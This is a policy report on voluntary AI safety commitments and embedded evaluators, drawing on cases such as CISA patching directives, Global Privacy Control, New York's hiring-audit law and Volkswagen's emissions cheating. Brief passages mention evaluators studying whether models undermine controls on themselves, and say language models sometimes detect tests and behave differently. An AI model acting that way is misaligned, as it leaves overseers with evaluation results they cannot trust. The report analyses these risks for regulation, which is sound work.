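Two of the signers had already brought in outsiders. In October Anthropic said that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their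 successors. Their access has limits, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let them explain those limits publicly. Readers need to know what the evaluators couldn't see in order to judge a report that finds no problems.

OpenAI's pilot also fell short of an earlier promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI mentioned only the Accord when it announced the programme. He still welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it. A company that has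 made several overlapping promises can choose which one to be measured against, and will tend to choose the vaguest.

### Are voluntary commitments worth having?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress has three serious bills on advanced AI before it, and most measures in the strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months. Legislation can also go out of date before it passes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change was one reason an earlier set of congressional AI proposals had become obsolete.

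Voluntary measures also let developers experiment. Nobody yet knows how much access an evaluator needs, or how to give it without leaking secrets, so a legislature that fixed the details now would be guessing. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying somewhat different arrangements.

The results can then serve as a template for law. The Biden administration said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that its 2023 executive order on AI had built on the voluntary commitments. The Accord says that its steps may later become law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations to verify safety. Both ideas resemble what some developers now do voluntarily. Pledges can also outlast binding rules, as when the government later rescinded the 2023 order but left the commitments in place.

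However, a company can decline to sign. Amazon and Microsoft signed voluntary commitments in 2023, but neither signed the Accord. Companies that do sign can comply only in part, or in ways that nobody can check, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge may make it look as if a company has acted when nothing has changed. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment support him on the need to end the race, since they amount to saying that slowing down alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage.

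A pledge may also reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for a federal law that Trump opposes. It's unclear whether Congress would have moved faster without the Accord, but the new bills suggest that it hasn't ended the demand for legislation.

Voluntary commitments look useful for practices that are new, fairly cheap and easy for outsiders to see, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators for a trial period, but weak for expensive security work and for delaying a profitable model. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify exactly what each company must do and what evidence would prove it, and that companies report publicly on their progress. Those changes would make broken promises easier to spot, but companies would still decide whether to honor their pledges.

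## Does behaviour change when a recommended software standard becomes binding?

Behaviour usually changes when a recommended software standard becomes binding, but many organisations still don't comply. Where outsiders can observe the practice, organisations bound by a rule comply noticeably more often than those it only advises, though roughly half of the bound organisations still fall short. Software is a good field for studying this question because the same text sometimes binds one group and only advises another, and researchers can test some requirements over the internet without anyone's permission.

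### A patching list that binds only federal agencies

In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian government networks, began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers were already using. A flaw goes on the list if it has an official identifier, a fix is available, and CISA has reliable evidence of attacks. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, attackers have exploited less than 4% of known flaws. A security team that starts with the list can therefore concentrate on a small part of its backlog.

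The list and its deadlines are binding on federal civilian agencies but only advisory for companies, hospitals and state governments. The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws on the list and six months to fix those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA later used three weeks as its usual deadline. It granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't apply a fix in time had to take the affected system off its network.

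The binding directive required agencies to report their progress, increasingly through an automated dashboard, but CISA did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In the toy model, this means the loss L was small but the chance of detection was high.

The best data on compliance come from Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet for vulnerable systems. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations to record when each one first and last showed a flaw listed in the catalogue. These records are evidence of actual practice because the scans detect flaws directly and don't rely on what organisations write about them.

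Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Agencies therefore met that deadline 57% more often, but still missed it almost half the time.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from legal status. Larger organisations fixed listed flaws faster in Bitsight's data, and federal agencies tend to be large. CISA also gives agencies scans, alerts and dashboards that make fixing flaws easier. An earlier directive, from 2019, already required agencies to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems, which are almost the only systems Bitsight can see, and Edwards has no figures for agencies from before either directive. The 15-point gap is therefore the difference between organisations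 subject to CISA's whole regime and those outside it. It also covers only the flaws Bitsight could detect, about a fifth of the list.

One comparison does favour the directive. Government bodies as a whole, including state and local ones that are not required to follow the list, were slow to fix listed flaws, so federal agencies evidently aren't quick just because they are public bodies.

### What the advice achieved by itself

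The organisations in Bitsight's data took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix unlisted ones, although almost none of them were required to follow the list.

Severity explains part of this, since nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast, but the list made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

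Even the comparison within a severity band doesn't isolate the effect of CISA's advice. Flaws get onto the list because attackers are using them, and software vendors and journalists presumably warn customers about many of the same flaws. Organisations also fixed listed flaws about 2.5 times as fast when criminals were known to use them for ransomware, which suggests that much of their response is to the danger itself. Still, a recommendation can plausibly change what people do when it tells them something new and useful, more so than when it asks them to spend money on a risk they already know about.

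More recent figures show that security teams' capacity limits how much they fix, whatever a standard's legal status. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) reports data from Verizon's annual breach study in which organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The number of individual instances needing a fix had grown by 78%. Security teams closed the ones they got to about as quickly as before, in a median of nine days, but got to a smaller share of them. A mandate can make this work a higher priority, but it doesn't provide more staff to do it.

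### Directive 26-04

In June 2026 CISA replaced both older directives with a new one, number 26-04. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. The new directive drops the single deadline for most flaws and asks agencies four questions instead:

- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
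- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. Agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw if at least two of the other three answers indicate high risk, and 14 days otherwise. For an unlisted flaw, the deadline can be three, 14 or 60 days, or there can be no set date, in which case the agency fixes it at the next major upgrade. For the most dangerous listed flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already got in.

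The directive also changed when the deadline starts to run, which Sistany explains is now the day CISA lists a flaw or the day an agency's own monitoring records it, whichever comes first. People normally have a reason not to look for problems if finding one creates a duty to act, and the same might be true of AI developers testing their models' capabilities. CISA limits this problem because the monitoring data reach its dashboard separately from the agency's decisions about what to fix, so CISA would see if an agency monitored less.

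Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory from the same day and will revoke the certificates of services that don't follow them after 7 March 2027. Other companies remain free to ignore the deadlines, although CISA "strongly encourages" similar steps, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that applies to everyone.

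By spring 2027, under similar deadlines, agencies will have a duty to report, cloud suppliers could lose a certificate, and everybody else will face no consequence. Comparing these groups should produce better evidence than the 2021 directive did. If cloud suppliers improve much more than agencies, the threat of losing business probably matters more than the duty itself.

### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

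Around 2010, browser makers and privacy researchers developed Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user. No law required websites to obey it, and most ignored it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) attributes Do Not Track's failure to its dependence on self-regulation.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically very similar. The browser again sends a yes-or-no signal with each request. But California's privacy law gives residents a right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and the state treats the signal as a valid way to use that right. Businesses covered by the law have to honour the signal.

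Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) differ in clarity as well as legal status. The group that worked on Do Not Track never got websites, advertisers and privacy advocates to agree on what a site receiving the signal had to do. GPC's request is narrower, and California's law defines it. Some of GPC's success may come from that clarity, which a voluntary agreement could in principle have provided.

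Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, crawled 11,708 sites and looked for those that appeared to sell or share personal information. They then read the codes in which some sites record whether a visitor has opted out. When the browser sent the Global Privacy Control signal, 44% of the sites with such codes recorded an opt-out in all of their codes in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

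That is a large improvement for a signal that most sites had ignored, but more than half of these sites were still disregarding a legal duty that any outsider could check. The true rate may be lower, because only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had any of the codes, and the percentages leave out the rest. If none of the excluded sites honoured the signal, the overall rate would be about 15%.

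### What happened when California tightened the law

*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan and Birrell, 2023) measured whether websites honoured the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal before and after California's revised privacy law took effect in January 2023. Each month from November 2022 to November 2023, a crawler in a Californian data centre visited 25,000 popular sites twice, once with the signal off and once with it on. A site counted as honouring GPC if its code changed from "not opted out" to "opted out" when the signal was on.

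| | November 2022 | January 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites honouring GPC | 235 | 715 | 814 |
| Of those, sites with no manual opt-out link | 23 | 197 | 340 |

The number of sites honouring the signal tripled in two months. The state's attorney general had already said that businesses must honour GPC, and had reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in August 2022, partly over its failure to do so, so GPC was already more than a recommendation. The revised law removed any doubt about the duty and gave companies a deadline.

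The revision also exempted businesses that honoured the GPC signal from the old law's requirement to put a link on their home page with the words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". By November 2023, sites that accepted the signal but had no link made up 317 of the 579 added since the first crawl (55%). Many popular browsers didn't support the signal at the time, so most visitors to those sites had no practical way to opt out. Some companies had apparently chosen the way of complying that would lead to the fewest opt-outs.

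When enforcement of the revised law began in July 2023, the number of privacy policies that mentioned such signals jumped, as it had in January, but the number of sites honouring the signal did not visibly jump. Companies may have updated their systems in January and left the policies for their lawyers to update later. But over the whole year, the number of policies mentioning the signals also grew more, rising about fivefold from 257 to 1,350, while the number of sites honouring the signal grew to about three and a half times its starting level.

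Some companies apparently stopped offering an opt-out once the law no longer bound them. The old law covered businesses handling the data of 50,000 or more consumers or households, and the revision raised the threshold to 100,000. Of the 2,429 sites that had an opt-out link in November 2022, about 24% later offered no way to opt out. Charatan and Birrell infer that these companies had fallen below the new threshold. The crawl data couldn't confirm this, and some of the companies may have stopped selling data or simply stopped complying. If the inference is right, these companies had complied because the law required it and stopped when it no longer did, even though they had already added the link.

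All these figures rely on a code that is the site's own statement, and a site could record an opt-out and still sell the visitor's data. The measure therefore falls somewhere between documents and observed practice. Charatan and Birrell cite earlier research that found only 12% of 464 sites honouring GPC in 2022, but samples differ between studies, so comparing that figure with the 45% of 2024 would not reliably show a trend. There is also no good control group, because researchers still know little about how cookie practices differ between sites that the California law covers and sites that it doesn't, as *PrivAudit* (2026) points out.

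Kochar and colleagues describe compliance in 2026 as improving steadily but slowly. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have all brought cases over Global Privacy Control (GPC), and from 2027 California will require every browser to include the signal. Breaches should then become more costly, because many more visitors will be sending the signal.

Technical changes may still matter more than either kind of rule. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 255 papers, concludes that regulation has changed web tracking more gradually than browsers have. Browsers can block a cookie without the website's cooperation. But trackers adapt to blocking too, and nearly 90% of websites now set tracking cookies under their own names, which browsers are less likely to block.

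### Disclosure policies for connected devices

A vulnerability disclosure policy tells people who find a security flaw where to report it and what will happen next. The UK government recommended such policies to makers of connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, in a 2018 code of practice. On 29 April 2024 it made a version of the recommendation compulsory under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Manufacturers selling in the UK must publish a contact point and say when people who report flaws will get an acknowledgement and updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

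Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has repeatedly surveyed device makers around the world and found that 9.7% had a disclosure policy in 2018 and 40.5% had one in 2025. Most manufacturers in the survey still had no policy a year after the UK mandate began.

The increase can't all be due to the mandate. Disclosure policies were already spreading while they were only recommended, and companies knew years in advance that the UK intended to legislate. The EU has also passed the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on connected products. According to Sistany, its duties to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, and its other requirements follow in December 2027. A manufacturer that published a policy in 2025 may have been preparing for the much larger European market.

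The survey is also an imprecise way to judge the UK law, because the law doesn't bind manufacturers that sell nothing in the UK. The share of companies with a disclosure policy dipped in 2023, shortly before the mandate. Companies have little reason to withdraw such a policy, so the dip probably came from a change in which companies the survey covered. Such changes can just as easily inflate the figure in another year.

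When Copper Horse applied a stricter two-part test in 2025, only 27.7% of companies passed, so nearly a third of those with a policy failed. The 2025 report also discusses tick-box compliance, an obvious risk because a manufacturer can publish an email address in an afternoon but needs engineers to read vulnerability reports and fix the flaws. A survey of websites doesn't show whether anyone answers. Researchers could find out by recording how manufacturers respond to genuine reports, which would test the law much better than another count of policies.

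### The UK government's own algorithm records

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was also voluntary at first. Published in November 2021, it is a template in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, what data the tools take in and how staff oversee them. In February 2024 the government announced that the template would become mandatory for central government departments.

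The announcement had almost no effect for most of a year. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that the public register held only nine records and that no Whitehall department had added one since the change. Ministers then promised more, and by January 2025 the register held 33, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which still considered progress too slow.

The register had more than tripled within about two months, after the voluntary standard had produced nine records in three years. But the timing suggests that making the standard mandatory was not enough on its own. The requirement had applied to departments since February, and the records arrived only after journalists had embarrassed the government. The requirement was also government policy, with no statute or fine behind it, so public criticism was one of the few sanctions available.

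We can infer little about compliance from the number of records unless we know how many tools should be on the register. The National Audit Office found that 32 of the 87 government bodies it surveyed in autumn 2023 were already using AI, but we can't work out from this how many tools should have been registered, because some bodies had several and some tools would have been exempt. A record also doesn't show that staff oversee a tool as the record describes.

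### How large is the effect?

The four cases don't support a single estimate of how much behaviour changes when a standard becomes binding. The patching comparison gives the cleanest estimate, a difference of about 15 percentage points between organisations facing the same deadlines at the same time. The change from Do Not Track to GPC looks larger. Sites generally ignored Do Not Track, while somewhere between 15% and 45% of the sites that seem to sell data honour GPC, but the two signals differed in more than legal status. The device survey and the transparency register mostly record documents, and a mandate would probably produce more documents even if practice didn't change.

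None of the comparisons isolates the effect of legal status, because governments rarely change it alone. CISA bound agencies and also gave them monitoring tools. California made a signal enforceable, defined what it meant and offered companies relief from another duty. Britain announced its device rules long before they applied, so some manufacturers may have complied early and made the recommendation look more effective than it was. Governments also choose whom to bind, and may well choose organisations that are able to comply. A better test would compare similar companies bound at different times, or companies just above and below a size threshold. California's revision would have allowed the second comparison if researchers had known how much data each site handled.

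Federal agencies faced no penalties for missing a patching deadline and still did better than everyone else, whereas most websites ignored GPC even though they could be fined for it. Monitoring probably explains much of the difference. CISA received regular data on every agency, but California's regulators have brought only a handful of cases, so an ordinary website could reasonably expect to avoid one. Agencies are also public bodies with no revenue at stake, so a company might take a duty without penalties less seriously.

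The privacy case is the closer parallel for AI developers, since complying with GPC costs a private company money. The parallel is discouraging because GPC compliance is far easier to check than the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities. However, AI regulators have an easier job in that they have fewer companies to watch. California would need to monitor many thousands of websites, while only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator with enough technical staff could examine each company.

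## Why do some mandatory rules produce only paper?

A mandatory rule produces only paper when a company can satisfy it, or seem to, without changing the practice it regulates. Some companies decided for themselves that the rule didn't cover them, some hired the people who checked them, and Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that detected when they were being tested. Regulators often made this easier by not checking whether companies complied.

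### A hiring law whose scope employers decide

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified the people the tool assesses.

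The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

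The data don't show whether the roughly 95% of these employers with no published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence such as a human's judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have an audit that it prefers to keep private. The paper calls this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from violations, so they can count only the employers that comply.

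Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. The law changed what this employer did, but in the students' count it would look the same as an employer that had ignored the law.

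Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a bad audit would be evidence for the plaintiff. The earlier cost model omits this risk because in it, the only cost of honest compliance is the price of the work.

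Published audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit under the law and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public. But applicants usually can't see what software an employer uses, and the notice is how most of them would find out. An employer that skips both the audit and the notice is therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that skips only the audit.

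The complaints system also worked badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

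New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted their results. DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the relevant expertise.

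Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. DCWP had therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak, because null compliance would leave little evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no proactive powers, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP has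 rarely tried it.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff than his predecessors. But the description covers the whole department and doesn't show that employers have changed how they handle hiring tools. Repeating the students' search would show whether more employers now publish audits, but not whether those that don't are breaking the law.

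### Hospitals that had the contracts but not the training

US hospitals must protect patient data under several sets of rules, including HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012) uses a survey in which 204 hospitals reported which of 17 security practices they had adopted and rated their own compliance. Their average rating for HIPAA compliance was 6.6 out of 7.

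Kwon and Johnson then sorted the hospitals into three groups with similar patterns of adoption:

| Practice | Strongest group (97 hospitals) | Weakest group (30 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures such as firewalls | 99% | 93% |
| Regular audits of data shared with outside organisations | 90% | 13% |
| Training programmes covering outside firms | 96% | 20% |

In the weakest group, 97% of hospitals had signed data-protection agreements with the outside firms. A signed agreement is easy to get and to show an inspector, whereas training and audits take continuing effort. The weakest hospitals were also smaller, so they may have had less money. All of this is self-reported, so the real gap between agreements and practice could be larger.

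Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) similarly distinguish hospitals that adopt security practices symbolically from those that adopt them substantively, and argue that the difference affects how much hospitals benefit from their spending.

### Do mandates help the weakest hospitals most?

Whether compliance prevents breaches is hard to measure, because a breach may also lead managers to rate their compliance lower. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) estimated both effects together, using data from 243 hospitals. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect in those with mature ones.

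The result makes sense if mature hospitals were already doing most of what the rules require, so that complying added little but paperwork. A weak hospital had more to gain from being made to do the basics. The hospitals again rated their own compliance, this time in surveys by Kroll (2014), a company that sells security services. Kroll warned at the time of a "checklist" mentality. It has a commercial interest in hospitals doing more than the checklist, but the finding for mature hospitals fits its warning.

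Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) followed 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*. It used a hazard model, which estimates how different factors raise or lower the risk that a hospital with no breach so far will have one. Proactive investments, made before any breach, were associated with a lower risk, while investments made in response to a breach were not. Outside regulatory pressure weakened the benefit of proactive investment. When the model measured investment in money, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower risk without legal pressure, but only about a 1% lower risk with it.

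In the same model, legal pressure was associated with a much lower risk of a breach, nearly 80% lower for a hospital with no recorded investment, which suggests that mandates don't backfire. That figure is an extrapolation and I wouldn't rely on its exact size, but the pattern agrees with the 2013 study. The law was associated with the largest reduction in risk where hospitals had invested least, and the reduction shrank as their investment rose.

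Hospitals choose when to invest, and careful managers probably invest early and also do other things that prevent breaches, so this kind of study may attribute the effects of those other measures to the investment. To correct for this selection bias, Kwon and Johnson modelled which hospitals invest proactively and used that model to adjust their estimates. The correction is only as good as the model's predictions of which hospitals do so.

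In a 2018 study the same two researchers looked at a federal programme that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic health records and protect the data in them. Hospitals attested that they had met the programme's requirements. The study paired attesting hospitals with similar ones that hadn't attested, and compared how breaches changed in each group. The results differed by type of breach:

- Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term, with no further improvement the next year.
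- Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and fell later.
- Malicious breaches by insiders showed no link to attestation.

Attestation evidently brought some benefits, though they were uneven. Matching can't remove differences that the data don't record, such as a hospital having just hired a good head of security. New record systems may also create risks, so *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* (Kim and Kwon, 2019) examines the pursuit of the programme separately from attestation.

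### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Some rules require tests of the product itself, but a company can still cheat if it knows what the test looks like. American emissions tests ran cars on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

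Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted using the software only after regulators made clear they might not approve its 2016 models.

Regulators can compare cars fairly only if they test them under the same conditions, but a test that never changes is easy to recognise. The EU later added road tests to its laboratory tests.

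An AI developer could run a required safety test in good faith and still record a misleading pass. Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use, so the result may be poor evidence of how the released model behaves.

### The Gujarat experiment

In most audit markets, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies do neither, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

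The Indian state of Gujarat had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

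The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
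- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

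The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. A few very dirty plants among those under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

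The decline came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over the limit rarely faced closure or disconnection, but those at more than ten times the limit did over 70% of the time. Better information seems to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

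The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the engineers. Still, the reform looks practical. The regulator took part from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and the researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

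### Five causes of paper compliance

These cases share five causes, and most of the cases involve more than one.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies judge whether the rule covers them | New York employers; Gujarat plants that filed no audit | A definition that outsiders can apply, or a duty to file reasons for claiming an exemption |
| The evidence consists of documents | Hospitals' agreements with outside firms | Observing or testing the practice |
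| The company chooses and pays its checker | Gujarat's old system; New York's bias audits | Random assignment, payment from a common fund, repeat checks |
| The company can predict the test | Volkswagen | Unannounced tests in ordinary use |
| The regulator seldom looks or acts | New York; Gujarat plants slightly over the limit | Routine checks, with penalties that follow from the results |

Removing one cause may leave the others in place. Gujarat's new system made auditors far more honest, but about 30% of plants still filed no audit in a given year, much as before. These plants usually claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them.

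The choice of auditor is a particular concern in AI because, under the White House Accord, each company hires its own. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and each has a reputation to protect, which should make them more careful than Gujarat's auditors were. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in a market with few auditors, but say that, judging by recent American history, it isn't enough without oversight. Random assignment would be harder in AI because evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, though Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such complex settings. Independently rechecking a sample of results would be easier to introduce and would let developers keep choosing their evaluators.

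### In defence of paperwork

Records that nobody reads at first can still make later enforcement possible. Volkswagen had told regulators in writing that its cars met the limits, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included importing cars by means of false statements. Defence suppliers that misstate their security in writing run a similar risk. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations only because the companies had published their audits, and they had much less to examine at companies that had published nothing.

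Paperwork can also be a first step for organisations that are doing very little. The hospital studies suggest that compliance has real benefits for the weakest performers, even if it produces only documents at the strongest.

A record helps enforcement only if it is specific enough for someone to check whether it is true. An engineer can check an auditor's report that a chimney emits 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but not a developer's statement that it "takes security seriously". For an AI test, a useful record would identify the model version, the date, the exact test and the full results, so that an evaluator could repeat the test.

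However, the more useful a record is to an investigator, the more reason a company has not to create it. In New York, a published audit could help someone sue the employer. A law could require companies to file full results confidentially with the regulator, which would reduce the risk of lawsuits and give companies less room to choose which results to show. The public would then depend on the regulator to review the files well, and DCWP's review of 32 companies shows that a regulator can fail at this.

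## What happens when the law rewards following a NIST framework?

Nobody has shown that rewarding companies for following a NIST framework changes what they do. Ohio has offered such companies a defence in court since 2018, and several other states have passed similar laws, but no published study appears to have examined whether these laws raised adoption or reduced breaches. The wording of the newer AI laws suggests that AI developers gain little from the reward.

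### A framework without a pass mark

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: make named people responsible for AI risks, write policies and train staff.
- Map: record what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with, whether to go ahead, and what to do if something fails.

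A developer following the framework would note that people might use its new model to build weapons, test whether the model could help them do so, and have someone with authority decide whether to release it.

The framework divides the functions into 72 more specific outcomes, none of which sets a passing score. In one, the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance. Under the framework, development should stop if a system presents an unacceptable risk, but each organisation decides what is unacceptable. It can also choose which outcomes to pursue, and NIST doesn't certify the result. As with other process standards, a developer could therefore release a model it had found to be dangerous and still truthfully claim to follow the framework.

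Most evidence of uptake comes from companies' own claims to follow the framework. Microsoft, for example, organised its 2024 report on responsible AI around the framework's four functions. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study belonged to a NIST consortium, but membership doesn't show that a company runs any particular test. For outsiders to check a claim, it would need to name the product, the version of the framework, the outcomes covered and the evidence for each. No leading developer appears to have published an outside audit with those details.

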